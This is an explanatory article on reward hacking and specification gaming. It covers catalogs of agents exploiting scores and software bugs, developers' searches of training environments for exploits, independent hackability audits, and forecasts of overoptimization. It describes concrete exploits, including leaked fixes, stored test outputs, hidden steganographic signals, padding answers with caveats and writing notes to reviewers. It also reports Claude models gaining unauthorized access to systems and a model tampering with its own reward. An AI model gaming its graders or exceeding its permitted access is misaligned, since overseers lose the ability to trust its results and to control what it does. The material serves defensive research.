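Published work had described flattery years before OpenAI's 2025 update. People who train game-playing agents and simulated robots can also read about earlier failures, including in three catalogs of systems that scored well in ways their designers did not intend. The catalogs show that some kinds of failure recur, but they cannot show how often designers foresee a failure because they mostly collect the ones that surprised somebody.

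### How researchers built the catalogs

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a spreadsheet of about 30 examples of specification gaming. Krakovna merged several existing lists, opened a form for new examples, and kept only clear hacks, leaving out behavior that was merely surprising or poor. The list had around 60 entries by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Part of its appeal is that the examples are funny, so people may be less likely to submit duller cases, such as an agent that learns a slightly worse policy.

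*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many candidate solutions, keep those that score best on a metric called the fitness function, and vary them to produce the next generation. The organizers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of those 32 became co-authors.

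In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (August 2026) extended the idea to the rest of machine learning. They posted a call on social media for cases in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", and wrote directly to researchers whose stories they had already heard. Of the 26 accounts they published, 16 are newly documented and 10 come from interviews, papers and posts. Some are not failures, including four that describe strong play in games such as Go and poker.

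The catalogs overlap. Krakovna's list drew on Lehman and colleagues' stories, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both papers, and Krakovna helped write the second. A case that appears in all three is therefore still one case. Retelling can also introduce small errors. For instance, Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training agents.

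### Agents that exploited the scoring

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three reappearing targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race". The agent's boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI reported no fix for this agent, but suggested learning from human players or adding human feedback.

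The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, had the same weakness. Each agent controls one unit, and the team earns points for removing the enemies' health and shields. Some enemy units have shields that recover after a pause in the fighting. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared these units, let their shields recover, and attacked them again. A patch stopped the exploit, although Dharna and colleagues do not say how.

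This failure leaves a visible sign. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, explains that the reward is scaled so that a team's total should lie between 0 and 20. Leaving bonuses aside, the total is

$$20 \times \frac{\text{health and shield points removed}}{\text{health and shield points the enemies start with}}$$

Suppose the enemies start with 300 points, and removing all of them once earns a total of 20. If 90 shield points recover and the team removes those too, it earns $20 \times 390/300 = 26$. A designer could have set an alarm for totals well above 20, with the margin needed because shields can also recover when the team isn't exploiting the reward, and *SMAClite* notes that totals above 20 remain possible.

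NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is so hard that designers knowingly chose an imperfect metric. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents almost never do this, so they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there, a problem for which Dharna and colleagues report no fix.

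Human graders can be fooled too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent controlling the hand learned from people who watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. It learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

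In CycleGAN, an image-translation system, the grader was a formula. One network, $F$, turns an aerial photo $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photo. Training makes the translated images look realistic while reducing

$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

which measures how much an image changes when the networks translate it and then translate it back. Here a lower number is better. According to Casey Chu and colleagues in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), the hope was that the map would hold the photo's information "semantically", as recognizable features. Instead, the network hid details in a faint pattern that people could hardly see. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photo, although that part of the map looked plain gray.

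Anyone could have derived this conflict from the formula. Suppose two photos differ only in the dots on one roof. A correct map does not show such dots, so both photos should produce the same map. But $G$ returns only one photo for each map, so it would get at least one of them wrong. The networks can reconstruct both photos only if the maps differ. We can predict hidden information from this argument, but not its form or whether training will find it.

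One later remedy, from *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), is to remove the faint pattern. The paper applies CycleGAN to microscope images of cell nuclei. It splits each generated image into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does, and deletes the finest. This also deletes some real detail inside the nuclei, which the paper describes as unnecessary for its task.

Peter Whidden's agent for the game Pokémon Red exploited a reward for exploring. The program stored reduced copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever a new screen had no close match among them. The agent soon left the starting room, but then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated flowers, water and wandering characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ from earlier ones to earn a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest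 of the map.

### Agents that exploited a fault in the software

The StarCraft agents also learned to run out of the area where the benchmark controlled them. StarCraft's own AI, which plays fairly well, then took over and fought for them. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team "thought training was progressing as planned". The designers changed the boundary rules so that StarCraft's AI could no longer take over.

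Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the designers had fixed the shield exploit. But Foerster says it happened in "the first experiments", which used no extra points to guide learning, whereas the shield exploit depended on points for damage. The order is therefore uncertain, but in either case removing one exploit would not have removed the other.

Another NetHack agent exploited the check for whether it had succeeded. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained it with an additional reward based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress. The agent passed the check 40% of the time, which surprised them because earlier methods had often failed. They then saw that it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Hallucination makes monsters look like other creatures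 at random, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The check was based only on appearance, so it recorded a success. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix.

### Which failures were predictable

The table lists answers to three questions about each case. None of the catalogs classifies its cases this way, so the answers are this reference's own judgments.

| Case | Fix | Had someone published the failure class? | Could a designer derive it from the reward and environment together? | Did it need an unknown bug? |
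|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat circles through targets | None reported | Yes | Yes | No |
| StarCraft agents let shields recover | Patch, details unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| NetHack agents stay on early levels | None reported | Yes | Probably | No |
| Claw only appears to grasp | Depth cues | Yes | Yes | No |
| CycleGAN hides details in maps | Filter in later work | Partly | Class only | No |
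| Pokémon agent watches flowers | Stricter test of novelty | Yes | Yes | No |
| StarCraft agents hand over control | New boundary rules | Only as "simulator faults" | No | Yes |
| NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | None reported | Only as "faulty checks" | No, except perhaps by an expert | Yes |

The flower case was the easiest to foresee. Researchers had already described the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck watching something that changes unpredictably. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2017 paper for it. Predicting this instance also required knowing that animations in the first town changed the screen enough to earn rewards. Whidden could have checked this by leaving the character still for a few minutes and counting the rewards.

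The claw gets a "yes" for publication because a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others had described the same kind of failure. In its example, a cleaning robot rewarded for a room free of messes covers them with something it cannot see through. Amodei and Christiano also worked on the claw experiment a year later. Knowing about this kind of failure evidently did not lead them to block the claw's version beforehand, though they may have expected something like it.

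CycleGAN is harder to classify. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could alter a network's output, and Chu and colleagues connect their finding to that work. But it is less clear whether anyone had described a network using such changes to pass information to another network.

The NetHack agents that stayed near the surface may not have been exploiting their reward. If an agent would soon die on deeper levels, staying put could be its best policy under almost any reward that values survival. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the same agents could go deeper when rewarded only for doing so.

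Another observer might classify the two bug cases differently. StarCraft may hand control to its own AI by design, in which case the fault lay in the benchmark's assumption that agents would stay inside the area. Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so an experienced player who read the check might have spotted the problem. "Unknown" here means the researchers apparently did not know about the problem.

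Hindsight also biases all these answers. Lehman and colleagues ask readers not to judge experimenters too harshly for missing what now looks obvious. A fairer test would give designers only the reward and a description of the environment, ask them to list the exploits they expect, and compare their lists with what the agents did.

### Why the catalogs cannot give a hit rate

Catalogs of surprising exploits omit those that designers foresaw and closed before training. Suppose designers foresaw and closed 150 of 200 possible exploits across many projects. Their recall was 75%, and the other 50 exploits surprised them. If they had instead closed 10 of 60, their recall would have been only 17%, but 50 exploits would still have surprised them. A catalog of surprises would look the same in both cases.

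The catalogs also omit false alarms. If a designer worried that a boat would drive backward and it never did, there is nothing to submit. The catalogs don't count rewards that worked either, so 60 examples could come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand. Krakovna's list grew from 30 entries to 60 in two years because people kept contributing, which doesn't show that failures became more common. Pan and colleagues' experiments do give a failure rate, with hacking in five of nine settings, but they used rewards that were flawed on purpose.

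Research papers do not fill the gap. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final successful experiments as if they were the only ones, which hides both the surprises and the fixes. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would help, especially if the survey also asked how many experiments each person had run. The answers would still depend on memory, so it would be better to ask researchers to write down what they expect before each run.

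### Recurring classes or labels added afterward

If failures fall into a few recurring classes, a designer can check for each class before training. Some failures recur in the catalogs. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground. Many grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high average speed. Krcah later selected creatures for how high their center of gravity rose, hoping they would jump, but some became towers that stood still. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some grew a long pole, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. They scored almost ten times better without ever jumping.

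Researchers can still be surprised by a kind of failure that has already been published. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues asked an algorithm to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk, including one in which its feet never touched the ground. They thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues included the story in their catalog. Several years later, Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to find varied ways of moving. They also assumed that it could not move without using its feet, but it fell over and slid along on its hips.

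A skeptic can answer that these similarities are easy to find once the stories are side by side, and the catalogs' own categories support this objection. Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of the reward from exploits of the environment. They classify the StarCraft agents that handed over control as exploiting the environment because the designers fixed the environment. They write that if the designers had added a penalty instead, the same behavior would have counted as an exploit of the reward. Because this classification depends on the eventual fix, it cannot help anyone predict the failure.

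One way to test the objection is to apply an old set of classes to later cases. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues described several causes of specification gaming: badly designed intermediate rewards, incomplete descriptions of the outcome, mistakes in human feedback or in what a model learns from it, and simulator bugs. The later NetHack and Pokémon cases all fit, but the test is easy to pass because an "incomplete description of the outcome" could cover almost any failure. Krakovna and colleagues note that the mistaken assumptions behind such failures are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

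Narrower questions are more useful. Asking whether an agent can earn the same points twice leads to the boat, the shields and probably the NetHack agents that stayed near the surface. Asking what the grader cannot detect leads to the claw and CycleGAN, and perhaps to the hallucinated Oracle. Asking what changes on the screen while the agent stands still leads to the flowers. These questions are easy to write now that the answers are known, so they still need to be tested on new cases. But a designer can check each one, and the problem of points that can be collected repeatedly was in print well before any of these agents exploited it. The case that scoring flaws can be predicted is therefore fairly strong.

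Exploits that rely on bugs are much harder to predict. In the Atari game Q\*bert, one team's algorithm exploited two bugs. In one, the agent jumped off the platform to lure an enemy into jumping too, which earned points for the kill without costing a life. People already knew about this bug, so a designer could have listed it. In the other, the agent finished the first level in a way that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. It scored nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. Even the game's original developers had not known about this bug, though they had worked on a different version.

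A failure list can still include signs of unknown bugs, such as a score far above the record or success that comes much too soon. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a system for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator and sometimes became zero, which looked like a gentle landing. Such signs will also raise false alarms. When Babak Hodjat's system produced a program that seemed too short to work, the experimenters expected to find a bug, but they tested it on every possible input and it was always correct.

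## Searching training environments for exploits before a run

Designers can rarely predict an exploit that depends on an unknown bug, but they can search for one. Before a training run, a developer can tell an AI agent to earn the reward without doing the task, fix whatever the agent exploited, and repeat. In 2026, three developers described how they checked their environments and what reward hacking they still found during training.

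Many of these environments involve coding. In a typical task, a model receives a software project from before somebody fixed a bug and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests determine the reward. The environment is hackable if a model can pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by copying the original fix, if it is still somewhere on the machine.

### Xiaomi's repeated search

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology company Xiaomi, describes how the company searched for exploits until it found no more. In early experiments, its models had repeatedly looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. Xiaomi therefore deleted leftover files that could reveal a solution, removed later entries from each project's version history, restricted network access, and told the models not to retrieve existing fixes.

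Xiaomi then had a "hack agent" attack the prepared environments. The agent checked for earlier exploits, which Xiaomi gave it as examples, and looked for new ones. It found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the cleanup had not covered. Xiaomi repaired the environments and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. The company tracked the share of environments the agent could exploit in each round and stopped when that share reached zero.

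Xiaomi kept auditing during training because an improving model may discover shortcuts the hack agent missed. On many of the coding tasks, an AI grader also compared the model's attempts and canceled the reward for any confirmed hack. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the run for both versions of the model. Each training step used 25,088 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 per step if the share refers to all rollouts.

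The low share is encouraging, but the search may not be the main reason for it. Canceling the rewards also discouraged hacking, and Xiaomi had trained the models on examples of corrected cheating before the run. To separate these causes, Xiaomi would need to train the same model on environments it had not searched. The count may also be too low, because the grader canceled rewards when it found that a model had relied on a leaked or outside answer, and it might not have counted a fix written only to pass the tests.

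Xiaomi released some of its environments, and outsiders found leaks in them. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) reports that 519 of 2,698 coding tasks (19%) still contained the finished implementation. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the released environments had leaks in their version history, but does not explain how these were counted. The released tasks may differ from the ones Xiaomi trained on, or Xiaomi may have reintroduced the leaks when it packaged the tasks. If neither is true, the hack agent's last round missed a well-known kind of leak that Xiaomi had specifically tried to remove.

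### What training revealed in the Avalon environments

Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning used 147 environments to train their model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They audited the environments before launch, but still merged 305 fixes to the environments' code, across 114 repositories, during the run.

Every one to three days, the team scanned the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for signs of hacking, such as attempts to read the grader's files or many sessions with exactly the same score. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, the team also reconstructed each submission and checked what it did.

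Some of the fixes were for technical faults. The table shows the main kinds of problem. The rows add up to more than 147 because some environments had several.

| Problem | What happened | Environments |
|---|---|---:|
| Leaked answers | Feedback, error messages or other output revealed the answer or details of the hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | Giving the same response every time earned much of the score | 16 |
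| Delegation | A program that agents were supposed to write from scratch relied on an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | Agents could find the solution in files, version history or online | 14 |
| Flawed reward design | For example, the reward grew with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Stored answers | A submission contained a table of expected outputs | 2 |
| Interrupted sessions | Memory limits, stalled servers and similar faults ended the attempt | 49 |

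A designer could have predicted the leaked answers by listing everything the model sees and checking each item for the solution. In one set of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests. The audits before launch still missed such leaks, perhaps because the text came from many parts of the software. Zarov and colleagues concluded that training the model was the most thorough audit, since it revealed many kinds of problem before anyone noticed them in the code.

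When the team closed one route to a solution, agents often found another. After the team removed solutions from the version history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions got the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Some tasks require downloads, so the team could not disconnect every environment and instead restricted which addresses each one could reach. A failure list that named only the version history would have missed the second route, while an entry such as "the model obtains the published fix by any means" would have covered both.

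In another case, the team correctly predicted the kind of exploit but prepared too weak a defense. Agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could see some of the test programs. The team expected that an agent might store the correct outputs instead of writing a working compiler, so it also tested submissions on altered copies of the test programs. The alterations were superficial, and one agent's stored outputs were still correct for all 518 altered programs. That submission scored 1,247, while the best legitimate one scored 289. After the team altered the programs more thoroughly, the stored outputs failed 98.6% of the time. Generating new test programs for each submission would remove the advantage of storing outputs.

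Zarov and colleagues do not report how many problems they had found before launch, so nobody can calculate the recall of those audits. Nobody can calculate it for the designers in the catalogs either.

### Constant answers and the near-zero test

In one of the Avalon environments, agents had to write a program that runs code in a format called WebAssembly. A submission that printed an error for every input scored 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

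The cause is a lopsided test set, as with the model that predicted re-posts almost perfectly by always answering no. Suppose a program has to accept valid files and reject faulty ones, and the test has 7 valid files and 93 faulty ones. This is the same balance as in the visible cases of another Avalon environment, where 93% expected failure. If $a$ is the share of valid files that the program accepts and $r$ is the share of faulty files that it rejects, a designer could score it by the share of all files it judges correctly, by the product $a \times r$, or by Youden's index:

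$$J = a + r - 1$$

| Submission | $a$ | $r$ | Share correct | $a \times r$ | $J$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejects every file | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each file | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest but imperfect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Scoring by the share of correct answers ranks the useless program, which always gives the same answer, above the genuine one. Scoring by the product fixes this but still rewards guessing. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a coin-flipper would have scored about 12,200 in a cryptography environment that used a product, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. Youden's index gives zero for both the constant answer and the coin flip, and the team adopted it for such tasks.

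The team also wrote automatic tests that submit trivial answers, such as always pass, always fail, an empty output or a fixed response, and require each to score about zero. A developer can run these tests before launch and whenever the scoring changes. They take little effort to run, and the developer does not have to predict what the model will do. The parked car served a similar purpose in the checks on driving rewards.

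However, the tests cover only the trivial answers on the developer's list. In one chemistry environment, agents had to name the ingredients for making a molecule. Returning the molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Testing only empty and fixed responses would have missed this, so the list should also include repeating the input.

### Anthropic's rollback and environment freeze

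In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), one sign involved a reward meant to encourage honesty, which the model kept raising by adding many disclaimers and caveats.

Anthropic does not give the formula, but a simple version shows how this can happen. Suppose a grader gives a point for each real weakness that an answer admits and takes nothing away for imaginary ones. The model then gains by mentioning any weakness that has even a small chance of being real. If the grader deducts half a point for each false admission, and $q$ is the chance that a weakness is real, mentioning it pays only when

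$$q - 0.5(1-q) > 0$$

or when $q$ is above one-third. A designer could have found the missing penalty on paper, before any training. Choosing its size is harder, because too large a penalty would teach the model to hide real doubts.

The second sign was less predictable. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to other environments whose instructions did mention one. A search that examined each environment separately could easily miss the habit, because it appeared in tasks that had not taught it. Anthropic changed the environments and returned to a version of the model from before the habit developed.

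Anthropic already had an automated system for reviewing environments before and during training, but people had to decide what to do about each environment it flagged. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. That figure also counts environments with other faults, such as tasks that are impossible to solve, so it doesn't measure how many environments could be hacked.

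Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Better detection alone would not prevent this. Suppose 100 environments are flawed, the monitor flags 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags. Then 72 environments get repaired and 28 remain flawed. Anthropic has since tightened its criteria for dismissing a flag.

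To see how much harm such flaws could cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. A companion post, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, adds that the model appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a misaligned way to earn a high reward. Concentrated training on hackable environments can therefore cause serious misbehavior, but the experiment did not measure how much harm a few would do in an ordinary training run.

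Anthropic's checks on finished models also missed severe misalignment. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated from the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The models had misread evidence that the systems were real, or had taken harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviors but had not identified how severe they could become. It had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

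In August Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the incidents. The later assessment found no single root cause. The rate of biased reasoning had not risen over training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. This failure therefore does not show that the environment review missed a particular loophole.

### Independent audits and how they confirmed exploits

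Outside researchers have measured what share of coding tasks an attacker can exploit. The share they find depends heavily on which attacker they use and how they decide that a passing answer is wrong.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. An AI attacker wrote code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each change that passed and the reference fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks were hackable.

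Without that comparison, the count would have been 14, including three tasks where the supposed exploit was the correct fix. When Rajan did not show a later attacker part of the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were identical to that fix apart from trivial formatting. If a bug needs only a small change, fixing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

A different patch can also be valid. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the task description mentioned, the rate fell from 22.4% to 8.2%. The tasks came from just two software projects, so neither figure describes coding environments in general.

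*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of tasks that agents perform by typing commands. Three leading models attacked 1,860 tasks without seeing the graders' code. A language model judged which passing attempts were hacks, and people checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no errors.

| Audit | Tasks | Attacker | Hackable | How auditors confirmed exploits |
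|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Rajan | 49 from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | Ran patches and compared them with the reference fix |
| Rajan | The same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | Same comparison |
| Rajan | 100 from SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23% | Exploit failed an extra test that the reference fix passed |
| Rajan | 112 from DeepSWE | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | Same extra test |
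| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 command-line tasks | Three leading models | 22% | Model judge, with a human check of 49 environments |

Nearly a quarter of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 were still hackable after its maintainers had spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing tasks. The two audits' rates of 22% and 22.4% are not directly comparable, because the audits used different tasks, attackers and definitions.

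Attack rates measure what the tests permit, not what a model will do when nobody asks it to cheat. Rajan studied the second question by examining 873 patches that researchers had used to train an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the task described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong, which is 6.9% of all the patches. Other AI reviews gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. The tests had therefore probably rewarded some wrong answers, though far fewer than one might expect from the attack rates.

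Repairs need the same kind of confirmation. When a language model wrote new tests to block exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the reference fix. In one run, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. A developer who relied on the judge would have started training with most of the exploits still open.

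### What an empty search predicts

A search that finds nothing rules out exploits that its attacker finds easily. Suppose an agent attacks an environment 300 times and always fails. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so the true rate is probably below 1%. But if every environment had a rate of 1%, a training step as large as Xiaomi's would contain about 250 hacks, and the model would learn from those that earned a reward. The model in training may also hack less often than the attacker, because nobody has told it to, or more often, because it has practiced.

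More attempts do not help if the attacker is looking for the wrong kind of flaw. Rajan had an agent spend up to an hour attacking each of 61 scientific tasks, and it succeeded on none. Rajan then tested 40 graders by damaging correct outputs in known ways, and five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had attacked four of those five tasks without success. It was looking for shortcuts, while the damaged outputs revealed tolerances that were too loose and values that the graders never checked.

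Examples of old exploits may not prepare an attacker for new ones either. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a test using about 750 coding problems the group built with 26 types of exploit. The group trained open models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, the two models it compared found about 35% of them. The training mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and Xiaomi's hack agent found many new exploits, so 35% is not a general detection rate. But the result is a reason to doubt that a search based on known examples will find every exploit.

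The models also differed in how often they used exploits without being asked to. A GPT-OSS model did so in about 25% of cases, and a Qwen model in fewer than 5%. A search could therefore give the same result for two models that would behave very differently in training.

Krakovna and colleagues note that better algorithms find loopholes that poorer ones miss, and the same is true of these searches. Rajan's rate on the same 49 tasks more than doubled when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the attacker. A search that finds no exploits can therefore go out of date during a single run, as the model being trained improves. Xiaomi's larger model rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on a coding benchmark during reinforcement learning, so by the end it could probably find exploits that it would have missed at the start.

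Zeng and colleagues tested directly whether a search by a weaker model protects against stronger ones. They moved each grader to a separate, isolated workspace, then had GPT-5.6-Luna attack and repair the environment for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if it found no further exploit. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked 102 of the repaired tasks:

| Stage | Successful attacks without the grader's code | Successful attacks with the grader's code |
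|---|---:|---:|
| Original environment | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| After isolating the grader | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs clearly helped and barely affected honest work. Opus 5 solved 93.1% of attempts before them and 91.2% after. But when the attacker couldn't see the grader's code, the last ten rounds reduced the attacker's success rate by only one percentage point, so more searching by the same weaker model would probably not have brought it close to zero. The results combine tasks where the search ended empty with tasks that used all 15 rounds, so the remaining 12.1% is not the failure rate of empty searches alone.

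Letting the weaker model see the grader's code partly made up for its lack of skill. The stronger model, which could not see the code, had a final success rate of 12.1% when the weaker model had access and 25.8% when it didn't. A company training its most capable model has no stronger one to run the search, but it can show its attacker the grader's code and repeat the search during the run with the newest version of the model.

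A search that finds no exploits is therefore good evidence that a run will contain fewer hacks, but not that it will contain none. A developer could turn the search result into a prediction by recording the highest share of confirmed hacks it expects. We could learn more about Xiaomi's search from its result of under 2% if the company had published such a forecast before training.

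## Forecasting when reward hacking will take over a training run

A developer that has searched its training environments for loopholes may still start a run with some in place, either because nobody found them or because closing them would break the task. It is hard to predict which exploit will appear, but easier to predict when a known one will become common, because a forecaster can define the behavior beforehand and count it in the logs. In 2026 several groups made or tested such predictions, building on work from 2022.

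### How far a flawed reward can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The metrics were smaller reward models trained on the gold model's choices between answers.

One way to optimize the metric is best-of-$n$: generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the resulting behavior had moved from the original model. Their distance, $d$, is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score followed

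$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the metric's flaws cancel it. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$, or about 150 answers. At $d=3$, or about 22,000 answers, it has fallen to 0.75, although the metric's own score is still rising.

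Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. They called this "a true advance prediction", and few results on reward hacking meet that standard. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a team could estimate the peak for a large reward model from smaller ones.

The peak also depends on how much data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly with

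$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons between answers and $K$ is the KL divergence that the team allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm. Data is an expensive way to move this limit. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

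Some failures are more sudden than these smooth curves suggest. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards, and with four of them true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain size. In one test, models controlled cars joining a highway and were rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of short journeys. Small models merged, slowing the other cars slightly, but larger ones stopped on the ramp, which kept the highway fast and left their own passengers stuck. Extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted this. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold for models capable of manipulating the reward model.

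### How a rare behavior spreads

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, studied timing by planting a hack. The company asked a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to write a story about an ancient forest. Without telling the model, it also rewarded stories that contained a particular word. In most of its experiments, the reward had the form

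$$R = (1-w) \times \text{visible reward} + w \times \text{hidden reward}$$

where the visible reward measures the stated task, the hidden reward is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the hidden part. A planted word makes counting exact, because a story either contains it or doesn't. The table shows how often each word appeared before training and how many steps passed before half of the stories contained it.

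| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

A behavior can spread only after the model has tried it. If the chance of a hack is 0.1% per rollout, the chance of at least one hack is about 1.6% in 16 rollouts and 6.2% in 64. A training step with 16 rollouts for each of 16 tasks has a 23% chance of containing a hack, so one will probably appear within the first few steps.

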